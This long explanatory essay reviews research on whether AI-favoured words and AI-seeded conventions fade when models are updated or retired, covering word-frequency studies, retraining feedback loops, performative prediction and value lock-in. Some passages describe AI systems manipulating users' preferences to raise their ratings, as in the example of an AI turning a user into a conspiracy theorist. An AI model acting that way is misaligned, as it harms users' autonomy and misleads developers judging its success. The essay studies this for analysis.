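Brinkmann and colleagues describe the strategy as "permanently" preserved in the nine populations, but this covers only the generations they tested. The share of populations using it fell from 100% to 60% over three generations. If losses continued at the same average rate, only about 22% would still use it after six more generations. Larger populations would probably keep it more often, since the strategy disappears only when nobody passes it on, which can happen by chance in a group of eight players.

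The strategy also lasted because it was better and people could see that it was. In a simulation by the same group, machines had a lasting effect when each simulated person copied the most successful predecessor available, but not when they copied someone at random. The strategy's difficulty mattered too. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without any machine, and they could not learn or pass on ones that needed long, precise sequences of moves.

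A player who accepted the early losses earned more whatever the other players did, just as starting file names with the year helps a person whether or not anyone else does it. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to self-enforcing conventions. If the machines had introduced a worse strategy, their low scores would have discouraged learners from copying it, and it would probably have disappeared within a generation.

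Copying successful people would not easily remove a convention. In a country that has switched to writing the day first, readers correctly understand the dates of people who use that order. A newcomer who copied whoever had the fewest misunderstandings would learn to write the day first, even if everyone would have been better off with the old order.

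## Whether AI-favoured words faded when the models changed

Most of the experiments in which machines were switched off lasted a single session, and few replaced the old machine with a corrected one. The vocabulary of scientific papers can be studied over a longer period and on a much larger scale. Early chat models used certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", far more often than people did, and later models use some of them much less. People kept using chat models, so the change resembles retraining a model more than retiring it. If writers had adopted "delve" into their own vocabulary, they should have kept using it after the models largely stopped.

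### The rise in papers and in speech

Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms associated with AI writing. The share of articles containing "intricate" rose from 1.6% in 2022 to 13.5% in 2024.

A list like this misses words that nobody has suspected. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 14,484 common English words in 2.5 million papers from five disciplines. Of these words, 796 had surged since 2022 and 199 had declined. The surging words, such as "underscore" and "establish", tend to be formal, while the declining ones, such as "good" and "happen", are short and plain. Some of these changes probably reflect new research topics or chance. But the pattern was strongest in computer science,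 where researchers adopted AI tools early, and weakest in mathematics.

The words also entered speech. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, describes a study by Yakura and colleagues of hundreds of thousands of hours of podcasts and academic talks. After ChatGPT's release, the use of "delve" and similar words in spontaneous speech rose abruptly compared with an estimate of how often people would have used them without it. No chat model was writing those sentences, so people had started using some of the words themselves.

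### The fall

In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) searched 14,262 papers for 17 words that earlier research had linked to AI. The papers came from all 44 proceedings of CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. Eleven words were more than twice as common in 2024 as in 2021 and 2022, but by 2026 only six were. The rise was about as large in papers that never mention language models, so it did not come from authors quoting the models.

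| What was counted | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" per 10,000 words, CHI papers | 0.07 | 0.64 | – | 0.06 |
| "Underscore" per 10,000 words, CHI papers | 0.12 | 0.83 | – | 1.23 |
| MDPI articles containing "delve" | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% | – |
| MDPI articles containing "intricate" | 1.6% | 13.5% | 10.7% | – |
| MDPI articles containing "underscore" | 0.7% | 11.7% | 21.0% | – |
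| English abstracts in Korean journals containing any of 33 marker words | 10% | 33% | 41% | 32% |

At MDPI, 30 of the 80 terms were less common in 2025 than in 2024. This count overstates how many different words declined, because Thelwall and Kousha counted forms such as "delve" and "delves" separately. Three of the 30, "thus", "moreover" and "furthermore", were already declining before ChatGPT could have had any effect.

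"Delve" comes closest to a full reversal. Its level before 2023 is probably a fair baseline, since nothing then suggested the word was about to become popular. At CHI it has returned to that level, but in MDPI articles it was still about four times as common in 2025 as in 2022. A gradual fall is to be expected, because articles appear months after they are written and people do not all change models at once.

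Authors moved further from their old style even as "delve" disappeared, because the new models favoured different words. The last row of the table comes from Lee, who used a fixed list of words known by 2024 as signs of AI. Lee also used half of the journals to identify 47 English words that had become unusually common by 2026, including "foundational", "merely" and "frameworks". In the other half, the share of abstracts with at least one of these words rose from 10% in 2022 to 49% in 2025 and 64% in 2026.

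### The case for newer models

Kosch and colleagues think AI-favoured words faded because newer models stopped producing them. Their main reason is that authors cut back on some of these words but not others. This is weak evidence, because authors avoiding words that might suggest AI use would also have been selective.

Lee has better evidence, from nearly 400,000 Korean abstracts and a test of what the models write. In the test, five models wrote or revised Korean abstracts from 2019 material, so that the topics predated ChatGPT. The table compares real abstracts with those that four of the models wrote from a title alone. The 2024 models are OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and EXAONE 3.5, from the Korean company LG. The 2026 models are a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each figure is the percentage of abstracts that contain the Korean equivalent of the word.

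| Word | Real, 2019 | Real, 2025 | Real, 2026 | 2024 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 4 | 12 | 8 | 72–77 | 6–20 |
| Emphasize | 4 | 9 | 6 | 35–53 | 4–12 |
| Explore | 2 | 5 | 3 | 33–72 | 2–6 |
| Elucidate | 4 | 8 | 14 | 2–13 | 21–35 |
| Examine | 9 | 10 | 16 | 5–12 | 26–29 |
| Imply | 5 | 13 | 22 | 16–27 | 27–41 |
| Structural | 3 | 6 | 15 | 2–3 | 2–6 |

The first three words fell in real abstracts between 2025 and 2026, and the newer models use them much less than the older ones did. "Elucidate" and "examine" rose, and the newer models use them more. "Imply" fits this pattern less well, because EXAONE was already using it in 2024 as often as GPT-5.6 does now. "Structural" does not fit at all, because it became five times as common in real abstracts although none of the models used it much under any instructions. Lee suggests that it may have come from other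 AI tools, or from a change in how people write that was unrelated to AI.

Chance could explain part of the fall. Lee chose the falling words because they had stood out most in 2024, and extreme values tend to be less extreme when measured again. But chance would not explain why two 2024 models from different companies overused the same words. The comparison is still rough, with 60 to 100 abstracts per model, and GPT-4o-mini's abstracts were shorter than the others, which lowers its figures.

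### Words that became suspect

A word can also fade because writers avoid it once it is known as a sign of AI. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked word use in the abstracts of 1.3 million papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work, month by month until the end of 2024. In March and April 2024, two studies by Liang and colleagues identified words such as "intricate" and "realm" as signs of ChatGPT. Those words began to decline in April. "Significant", which is also common in ChatGPT's writing, kept rising. Geng and Trotta suggest that it was too ordinary to look suspicious, and that few people had read the paper in which they themselves pointed it out.

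Stigma of this kind can reverse a shift without any action by the developer. Readers may think less of a text that contains "delve", which gives each writer a reason to avoid the word, and "explore" is an easy substitute.

Authors can also tell the model to avoid words that have become stigmatised as signs of AI writing. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to avoid four such words while revising abstracts, it used them less but did not stop completely. Authors can therefore reduce the use of these words without writing more of the text themselves.

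Detection tools strengthen the same incentive. In *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) built a mathematical model in which writers choose how much of a text to give to an AI and how much effort to spend removing the feature a detector penalizes. They proved that introducing a detector never increases that feature, though it can increase the use of AI.

A fall in the use of "delve" is not evidence that people rely less on AI. An author might write without AI because its drafts are full of clichés, even though its arguments are slightly better. If a strict detector also flags clichés in the author's own writing, the author has to edit them out with or without AI. AI drafts then lose their main disadvantage, so the author may start using them and remove words like "delve".

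Jagadeesan and colleagues also looked at the 100 words that changed most in computer science abstracts in each of nine three-year periods. Style words that rose and then fell were far more common in 2022–2025 than in any of the eight earlier periods, so the usual turnover of academic fashion does not fully explain the pattern. The researchers acknowledge that newer models may have contributed to the fall.

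Some words did not decline after researchers publicly identified them as signs of AI writing. Researchers had identified "underscore" along with "delve", but its use kept rising. "Pivotal", one of the four words that Liang and colleagues highlighted in April 2024, appeared in 17.9% of MDPI articles that year and 18.0% the next.

Stigma can also push a word below its earlier level of use, because people who had always used it may drop it to avoid suspicion of using AI. Kosch and colleagues report that seven of the eleven words that had more than doubled in use ended up below their 2021 and 2022 level, though for "delve", at least, the difference is too small to mean much. If stigma keeps such words rare, their absence depends on readers' disapproval, as a sanction-dependent norm does, and some of them could come back once readers stop caring.

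### What the timing can settle

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, a month after the decline on arXiv began, so it cannot have started that decline. This counts against Leiter and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-4o was the cause. Geng and Trotta also argue that a drop caused by any new model would have come later. That is less certain, because people also used other models, and developers update models already in use.

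Knowing when a decline began also does little to explain why it continued. Authors may have started avoiding "delve" in April 2024, and later models may then have used it less, so that authors no longer needed to avoid it. From then on, the models, the detectors and the words' reputations were all changing and influencing one another. For example, a developer whose model is mocked for using "delve" has a reason to train it not to. Yearly counts of published papers cannot separate these causes.

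The effects of stigma and of model changes are easier to separate where one was weak or absent. In April 2024, the suspicion had spread but GPT-4o had not yet been released. In Korean, "contribute" is an ordinary academic verb that authors had little reason to be ashamed of, yet it declined after newer models began to use it less. Most likely, stigma started the decline of a few notorious English words, while changes in the models explain much of the turnover among words that attracted less attention.

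### What did not fall back

Far more words stayed common than declined. Bekkerman and colleagues found only 71 words that rose and then dropped by 2025, compared with 796 that surged. But a word's continued popularity is evidence of a lasting effect only if the models have stopped overusing it, because otherwise they are still adding to its use.

The Korean word for "contribute" comes closest to meeting that condition. In 2026 it appeared in 7.8% of abstracts, about 1.6 times the rate Lee estimated from the trend before ChatGPT. The remaining excess could be a habit people picked up from the older models. It could also come from authors who still use those models, from abstracts written well before they were published, or from Claude Sonnet 5, which still put the word in 20% of its abstracts.

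Prose in CHI papers also became denser and stayed that way. The average word was about 5.2 letters long for nearly four decades, then grew to 5.4 by 2023 and 5.8 by 2026. The typical paper's Flesch score, which is based on word and sentence length, fell from 32.3 in 2020 to 18.6 in 2026. A score below 30 means a text is very difficult to read.

This is weak evidence of a lasting AI effect, mainly because the change started too early. Kosch and colleagues date the break in the use of long words to the 2021 CHI conference. Authors submitted those papers in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021 and nearly tripled in size during the period, which brought in many new authors.

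Kosch and colleagues conclude that AI sped up an existing trend toward denser prose. Consistent with this, reading ease fell most steeply between 2025 and 2026, though that finding is based on a single year's papers. Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, authors still use it, so nobody knows whether their prose would become simpler without it. If it did, it should return to the level the earlier trend would have reached, which is probably denser than the prose of 2020.

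### Model output and human usage

The fall of "delve" is weak evidence that self-enforcing conventions can be reversed, partly because models wrote many of the words in these counts. If an author pasted in a model-written paragraph containing "delve" in 2024 and one containing "merely" in 2026, the author's own vocabulary may not have changed.

Nobody knows how much of the text this applies to. Lee chose 47 Korean style words in the same way as the English ones. In the half of the journals used for the count, 60% of the 2026 abstracts contained at least one of these words, compared with the 27% predicted from the earlier trend. If AI is responsible for the difference, it affected at least 33% of those abstracts. But that figure includes abstracts by people who wrote without a model in a style they had absorbed from AI, and word counts can't be used to separate these from abstracts written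 with a model.

There is weak evidence that whole texts changed at once. In 2026, the plain Korean verb for "take a look at" appeared in 7.3% of abstracts that contained one of the rising words and 12.7% of those that did not. If people had picked up new words one at a time, the old and new vocabularies would probably have mixed more. A model that rewrites entire abstracts would produce this separation, but so would an author who had fully adopted the new style.

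The other problem is that people lose very little by choosing a different synonym. Someone who writes "explore" where colleagues write "delve into" is just as easy to understand. The pressure to match others is therefore probably too weak to keep "delve" in use once models stop promoting it, whether or not the word carries a stigma. Its disappearance is almost no evidence about what happens to practices where that pressure is strong.

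Words that people need to share would make a better test. If a model had popularized a new name for a statistical method, for instance, authors might keep using that name after the model stopped, because readers would search for it.

Unscripted speech would avoid the first problem, because speakers choose their own words. It would also help explain results like the slight similarity that remained in students' ideas after they lost access to ChatGPT, by showing whether such traces last for years in ordinary life. Kosch and colleagues and Lee both cite the study by Yakura and colleagues, but only for the rise in AI-favoured words. A useful comparison would track the same words in conversation through 2025 and 2026, after they had faded from papers.

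If speakers kept saying "delve" as often as they did in 2024, that would show that an AI model had changed human usage and that newer models had not changed it back. It would show that "delve" had become a convention only if people also used the word more with listeners who used it themselves. If "delve" faded from speech instead, the cause could be less exposure to the word or a fear of sounding like ChatGPT. Researchers could separate these causes by tracking words that the models have dropped but that never became notorious as AI words.

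## Retraining a model on people it has already changed

Later chat models use "delve" much less than the early ones did, but a successor does not always drop a convention its predecessor started. Developers train new models partly on what people write, how they rate answers and what they say they want. If an earlier model has changed those people, its successor can learn the change from them and keep it going. Most research on this loop concerns opinions and preferences rather than conventions.

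### How the loop works

1. A model changes what some people do or think.
2. Their writing, their ratings of the model's answers and their replies to surveys record the change.
3. The developer trains the next model on those records.
4. The new model gives people back the view they now hold, which seems to confirm it.

Suppose nobody thought it acceptable to send a machine-written condolence letter until an assistant began recommending them. The share of people who accept such letters, *x*, then rose from 0 to 0.6. The developer now retrains the assistant. Let *m* be the share of conversations in which the new version recommends a machine-written letter, and suppose that public opinion moves 10% of the way towards the assistant's advice in each round:

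*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + 0.1 × [*m*(*t*) − *x*(*t*)]

If the developer trains the new version on current opinion, *m* equals *x*, so the assistant recommends the letters 60% of the time and opinion stays at 0.6. If the developer uses only records from before the shift, *m* is 0 and opinion keeps 90% of its value each round. After ten rounds it is 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.21, if nothing else sustains it.

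This works only if the developer keeps using the old records. If the developer starts from them but then moves the assistant 10% of the way towards current opinion in each round, the assistant and the public converge at 0.3, and half of the shift becomes permanent.

In this example, retraining on current opinion has the same effect as retiring the assistant, because neither shifts people's opinions. But a model can exaggerate the opinion it learns. If it always gave the majority's answer, it would recommend the letters every time, and acceptance would reach 0.86 after ten rounds.

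The records may also conflict. In the day-first country, a new model would learn from people's letters to write the day first, but those people might say in a survey that they prefer the month first.

### When people also match one another

Now suppose that people also move towards the majority's view in each round. The share who accept the letters then moves towards 1 if it is above half and towards 0 if it is below. The table gives this share after ten rounds, starting from 0.6.

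| New assistant's advice | No matching | Weak matching (5% a round) | Strong matching (15% a round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows records from before the shift | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Follows current opinion | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Always gives the majority's answer | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Weak matching slows the correction at first, but acceptance falls below half in the third round, and from then on matching speeds the correction up. With strong matching, the pull to match and the pull of the correction cancel at 0.6, so the correction makes no progress. An assistant that follows current opinion does not oppose the pull to match, so acceptance keeps rising after the supposed correction.

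This depends on people siding with the majority, as they do under a convention. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people who instead drift towards the average of their neighbours' values. If neighbours influence each other equally, averaging makes people more alike without moving the overall average, so it would not protect the 0.6 from a correction. Strong averaging causes a different problem when two groups live in circumstances that suit opposite values, +1 and −1, because it leaves both near 0, which suits neither.

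### Models that fit the people they produced

A new model that matches current opinion will do well in any test against current opinion, even if an earlier model shaped that opinion. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of this problem in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that forecasts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

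Suppose that 30% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank forecast a 50% risk for them. Each point the forecast drops lowers their interest rate, which cuts the real risk by a quarter of a point. The bank forecasts 30%, and only 25% default. It retrains on that result and forecasts 25%, and 23.75% default. If the bank keeps retraining, its forecasts settle at about 23.3%, where the forecast equals the default rate it produces.

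This is a stable point: a model that fits the data produced by its own use better than any other model would. If D(*θ*) is the data that people generate when the developer deploys model *θ*, and ℓ is the error on one case *z*, a stable model *θ*ₛ satisfies

*θ*ₛ = argmin over *θ* of E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from D(*θ*ₛ)

Retraining a stable model returns the same model, so the developer sees no reason to change it. But another model might have a lower error once people adjust to it. In the bank example, with numbers adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a 10% forecast has a lower average squared error than the stable forecast (0.170 compared with 0.179), even though 20% of the borrowers then default. The 10% forecast is less accurate about the risk, but it makes the borrowers more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable model and the best one are close when the model's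 influence is weak and the error function is well behaved. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case where the stable model can be worse than the best one by any amount.

Repeated retraining is certain to reach a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the data can move when the model changes by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and β limits how fast that function's slope can change. With squared error, as in the bank example, γ and β are equal, so the data must move less than the model does. Each retraining then multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ, which is a quarter for the bank. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that because the model keeps getting closer without quite arriving, developers in practice stop once the updates are small enough.

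Without these conditions, retraining can go on forever. Suppose an outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise. A model that predicts 1 produces 0s, so the developer retrains it to predict 0, which produces 1s, and the cycle repeats. Sudden jumps like this occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

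Farina and Perdomo show that developers can avoid the problem by choosing at random among several models. If the models come from a no-regret algorithm, one whose average error is eventually no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, the mixture becomes stable however people respond. In the example with 0s and 1s, a mixture of predictions just above and just below one half is very nearly stable. But a stable mixture may still lead to a population that nobody wanted.

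### Populations with memory

The original theory assumes that a given model always produces the same population, whatever came before it. Under this assumption, restoring an old model would restore the old population, so the theory rules out hysteresis.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) removed this assumption by letting people's next state depend on both their present state and the model. A stable outcome now consists of a model and a population, where the population stays the same under the model and the model is the best fit to that population.

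One of their examples has the same form as the condolence letters. In each round, a fraction δ of the population's behaviour responds to the current model, and the rest carries over. If δ = 0.1 and the assistant copies current opinion, every level of acceptance is stable. The assistant and the population match as well at 0.6 as they did at 0 before the shift. A developer who checked only whether the assistant agreed with its users could not tell which of the two histories had occurred.

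Brown and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable pair if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

where ε now limits how strongly the next state depends on the present one as well as on the model. With squared error, ε has to be below one half. In the condolence example it is 0.9, because 90% of opinion carries over from round to round. The longer people hold on to what they have learned, the less this theorem can promise about where retraining will end.

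Accuracy can also level off long before the model and the people it affects stop changing. Brown and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjusted their applications to a bank's model, some later than others. The model became highly accurate well before it and the applicants stopped changing, except when applicants responded very strongly. High accuracy shortly after retraining is therefore weak evidence that people have finished adjusting.

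The condolence example so far leaves out people's own views. Suppose something other than the assistant, such as receiving these letters, also moves opinion 5% of the way back towards 0 each round. Even if the developer trains only on current opinion, acceptance then falls to 0.36 after ten rounds and eventually returns to zero. Training on the old records lowers it to 0.12 after ten rounds.

Hardt (2026) proves more generally, in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, that if part of what a model predicts does not depend on the model, such as a product's real quality, then suitably regularized retraining converges towards the direction of that part, even if it is small. (Regularization penalizes large model parameters.) This suggests that retraining on current data can undo a shift away from something people value independently of the model.

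If neither date order is better, people's experience provides little evidence against the one the model seeded. Retraining on current usage would therefore settle on that convention, whereas it might gradually undo an opinion that people's experience contradicts.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the loop can lead a whole population to a confident false belief. In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps taking noisy measurements and tells the AI what they believe overall. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Users then treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI learns from these overconfident beliefs and reports them again.

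The outcome depends on trust. Let *N* be the number of users plus the AI, *λ*₁ the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and *λ*₂ the weight users give the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. Old evidence grows with every trip around the loop if

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, and everyone's estimate converges on the truth. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21. The double-counted evidence then grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a constant rate, so early errors outweigh later measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimates in this case have no chance of converging on the true value. The proof doesn't establish how far off they will be, and a population could lock in an estimate that is only slightly wrong. A large population doesn't automatically push the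 product above 1, since people tend to give each person in a poll of millions less weight than each friend in a small conversation.

The same equations imply that this kind of lock-in would end if the developer retired the AI. Each user keeps a private estimate, based only on their own measurements, and adds the AI's report to it afresh in each round. Without the report, users would be left with only their private estimates, which converge on the truth. Retraining the AI to ignore users' beliefs and rely on its own measurements would also end the lock-in. Real people are unlikely to keep their own estimates separate from what an AI tells them. The medical students who kept making an AI's mistakes after it was gone had no private judgement that the AI hadn't affected.

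Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1-Nano, whose only information was the agents' opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds. Simple averaging would have left it near 0.5, so the loop must have amplified something, as the assistant that always gives the majority's answer does. But the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, and language models may be easier to sway than people.

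### Drops in diversity after new releases

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with broad topics near the root and specific ideas at the tips. Their main measure of diversity was how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in this tree. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

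Over the whole period, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. This gives little support to the idea that using a chatbot narrows what people talk about.

The researchers also checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a new version of a model. If new versions learn from people whom old versions have influenced, each switch might speed up the loss of diversity. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches with enough data. Results on the other measures were mostly similar, though several for the last GPT-3.5 switch were not statistically significant. The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after the switches, but only two of the results were significant, and the result on the main measure fell just short of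 significance (*p* = 0.07).

The method, a regression kink design, assumes that most other influences change smoothly. If people's interests drift gradually, a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch probably has something to do with the switch. The site usually switched versions later than OpenAI released them, so the bends are less likely to reflect launch publicity.

But when the model is switched, the new version may also be better at certain tasks, refuse different requests or write in another style, and any of these could change what people ask. Diversity could then fall even if the developer had trained the new version on no recent human data. Judging by their version numbers, two of the GPT-3.5 versions were also only about three months apart, which leaves little time for people to change, for a developer to collect their new views and for a new model to learn them. Finally,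 what people type to a chatbot shows what they use it for, which may differ from what they believe.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and are not sure why the drops occurred. They propose randomized trials, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. To test the loop itself, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one on records from before people used the earlier version and one on recent records, and assign them to users at random. If the loop matters, the model trained on recent records should preserve more of the earlier version's influence.

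### Earlier values, present values and considered ones

Even a developer who fully understood the loop would have to decide which values the corrected model should serve. For the condolence letters, the model could serve the values people held before the shift, when nobody accepted such letters, or the values they hold now, when 60% do. It could also try to find out what people would endorse if they knew how the assistant had changed their minds.

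In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight goals a designer could give an AI whose users' preferences may change. They find that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be very useful.

One reason to serve people's earlier values is that the first model did not create them, but this holds only for values that predate its influence. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the developer asks Bob what he wants only after this has happened, an AI that follows his answer will keep him a conspiracy theorist, even if he later begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodic retraining may not end it, because Bob will repeat that he wants more conspiracy theories.

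Genuinely old values can also be a bad guide. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

A developer could instead aim for the values people would have by now if the AI had never influenced them. This makes the baseline for reversal, *x*₀(*t*), the training target. But it also excludes any improvement the AI caused. If an assistant had persuaded people to be kinder to strangers, the developer would have to treat that added kindness as an error to correct.

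### The case for present values

People as they are now have to live with the corrected model. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. Refusing would respect her earlier plan but override what she wants now.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that schools, public health campaigns and therapy all shape preferences on purpose, and that people often consider this legitimate. An AI model's influence on someone's view therefore does not by itself make the view worthless. Someone who came to accept machine-written condolence letters may have had good reasons, such as receiving one that helped.

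Restoring people's earlier values also influences them. An assistant that uses old records to bring acceptance down from 0.6 to 0.21 is changing the minds of people, most of whom have not asked it to.

Old records also become less relevant over time. Tomašev and colleagues calculate how far people's values lag behind steadily changing circumstances when an assistant keeps pulling them towards its record of their past. In time steps, the lag is

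(*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*)

where *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast it updates its record, and *w* is how fast people learn from their surroundings. With the paper's default settings (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05), people are 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull. An assistant that updated ten times as fast would cut the lag to 22. One that relied permanently on old records would have an update rate of zero, and people would fall further behind for as long as their circumstances kept changing. The effect compounds if institutions follow public opinion, because then the institutions slow down as well.

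This is a strong argument against freezing a model on old records, but a weaker one against using them for a limited time. The calculation assumes that changing circumstances make some values more suitable and that people are moving towards them. A shift that an assistant caused by mistake may not bring people any closer to suitable values. Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's influence whenever people's values are far from what suits their circumstances. This works in a simulation, where the programmer sets the right answer, but a real developer would have to judge which values suit people's circumstances.

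### The case against rewarding influence

If a developer judges a model by how well it satisfies the preferences people end up with, the model can score well by changing those preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob at first rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. After one exposure, he believes them and rates each further one at +100. An AI that maximizes the total of his ratings as he gives them loses 100 points on the first step, recovers them on the second and gains from the third onwards. By the end Bob is satisfied, and someone who looked only at his ratings might think the AI had served him well.

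An AI can learn to change its users without anyone intending it, simply by finding through trial and error that some users are easier to please afterwards. The developer can remove this incentive by counting rewards over a shorter period, so that the rewards from changing users come too late to count. But a shorter period can create other incentives, such as offering clickbait, which pleases people once and later makes them trust the service less.

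The same problem arises between one generation of models and the next. If a developer trains each new model on current opinion and treats users' agreement as success, any lasting influence from earlier models will count in the developer's favour. The developer would then have little reason to look for such mistakes or correct them quickly.

A developer can avoid rewarding an assistant for influencing its users without forcing old values on anyone, because how the assistant treats users is separate from how the developer scores it. The corrected assistant could help people write whatever letters they now want. When judging the earlier assistant, the developer would exclude approval that the assistant itself had created and ask people it had not influenced, where such people exist.

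Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter test. An AI should influence people only if every version of them, before and after the change, would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, the AI passes only by doing nothing. But some corrections might pass easily. If an assistant spelled out the month in every date, readers who write the day first and readers who write the month first would both understand the dates, and few would object.

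### What people would endorse if they knew

The remaining option is to tell people how the shift came about and ask what they want now. This respects their current judgement without accepting every current preference uncritically. It also fits Kanwal and Tran's argument that developers should judge an AI by how it changes people's preferences over time, and that those changes should be ones people endorse on reflection.

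The AI's influence may also shape how people reflect on it, though. Bob, told that an AI had made him a conspiracy theorist, might reply that it had opened his eyes. The developer's wording also matters. Kanwal and Tran cite the well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. People would probably respond differently to "Our assistant misled you about these letters" than to "our assistant introduced you to these letters". The developer could try both wordings on random groups and give less weight to any view that changed with the wording.

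Even an honest and stable answer about what people want is less decisive for conventions than for opinions, because people who sincerely wanted the old date order back would still need an assistant that writes dates the way their readers do.

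## What remains after a model is retired

A developer that retires a model no longer has to decide whose values it should serve, but retirement ends only part of the model's influence. If the developer withdrew the day-first assistant, it would stop drafting letters and answering questions. Several things would remain:

- the documents it had already written, in people's files and on the web
- any copies of the model that other people held
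- newer models trained on its writing
- its users' expectations of how an assistant should behave

A retired model's answers may stop in stages. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model stayed available through the API, which lets other companies' software send requests to it. OpenAI plans to shut down the last two standard API versions on January 14, 2027, and some customers may be able to buy access even after that. A customer-service bot could therefore still be giving people GPT-4o's answers in December 2026.

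### Names and phrases in other models

Developers train models on text from the web, which includes the output of older models. Some also deliberately train on another model's answers, which is called distillation. The easiest trace to count is a model introducing itself as another company's product. In December 2024, users noticed that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem* quotes one user who got that answer in 5 of 8 tries.

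Larger surveys have found the same thing in many models. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found it in 7 of 27 models. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports it in more than a third of 102 models. *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a later survey on the same forum, reports it in about 60% of 190 models.

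These figures do not show that the problem is growing, because both LessWrong surveys counted any model that gave even one wrong name, and the later survey asked far more questions. A model that gives a wrong name 1% of the time has a 43% chance of doing so at least once in the March survey's 56 requests, and a 96% chance in the later survey's 320 short questions. The typical model in the later survey gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers, but a minority did so often enough to bring the overall rate to about 8%.

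Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude. One Google model, asked in Japanese, answered that it was GPT-4o.

A model that gives the wrong name for itself has not necessarily learned from another model's answers. It may have learned from news stories and forum posts that AI assistants are usually called ChatGPT. Li and colleagues found that models that misidentified themselves wrote quite differently from the models they named, and concluded that the cause was hallucination rather than copying. The difference is good evidence that these models were not renamed copies, but they could still have picked up the name from their training text, as the researchers suggest.

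The case for distillation is stronger when a model keeps calling itself by the same wrong name. When three versions of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, misidentified themselves, they said they were Claude at least 95% of the time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has accused Moonshot and two other companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. But Claude models have also called themselves Qwen or DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, possibly because those names are common in Chinese text about AI.

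Developers seem able to remove a wrong name quickly. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, questioned 16 models indirectly, for example by asking what a museum display would say about who developed them. Individual models made direct false claims about their identity in 0% to 82% of conversations. Between one version and the next, the rate fell from 61% to 11% for Kimi and from 74% to 14% for Alibaba's Qwen.

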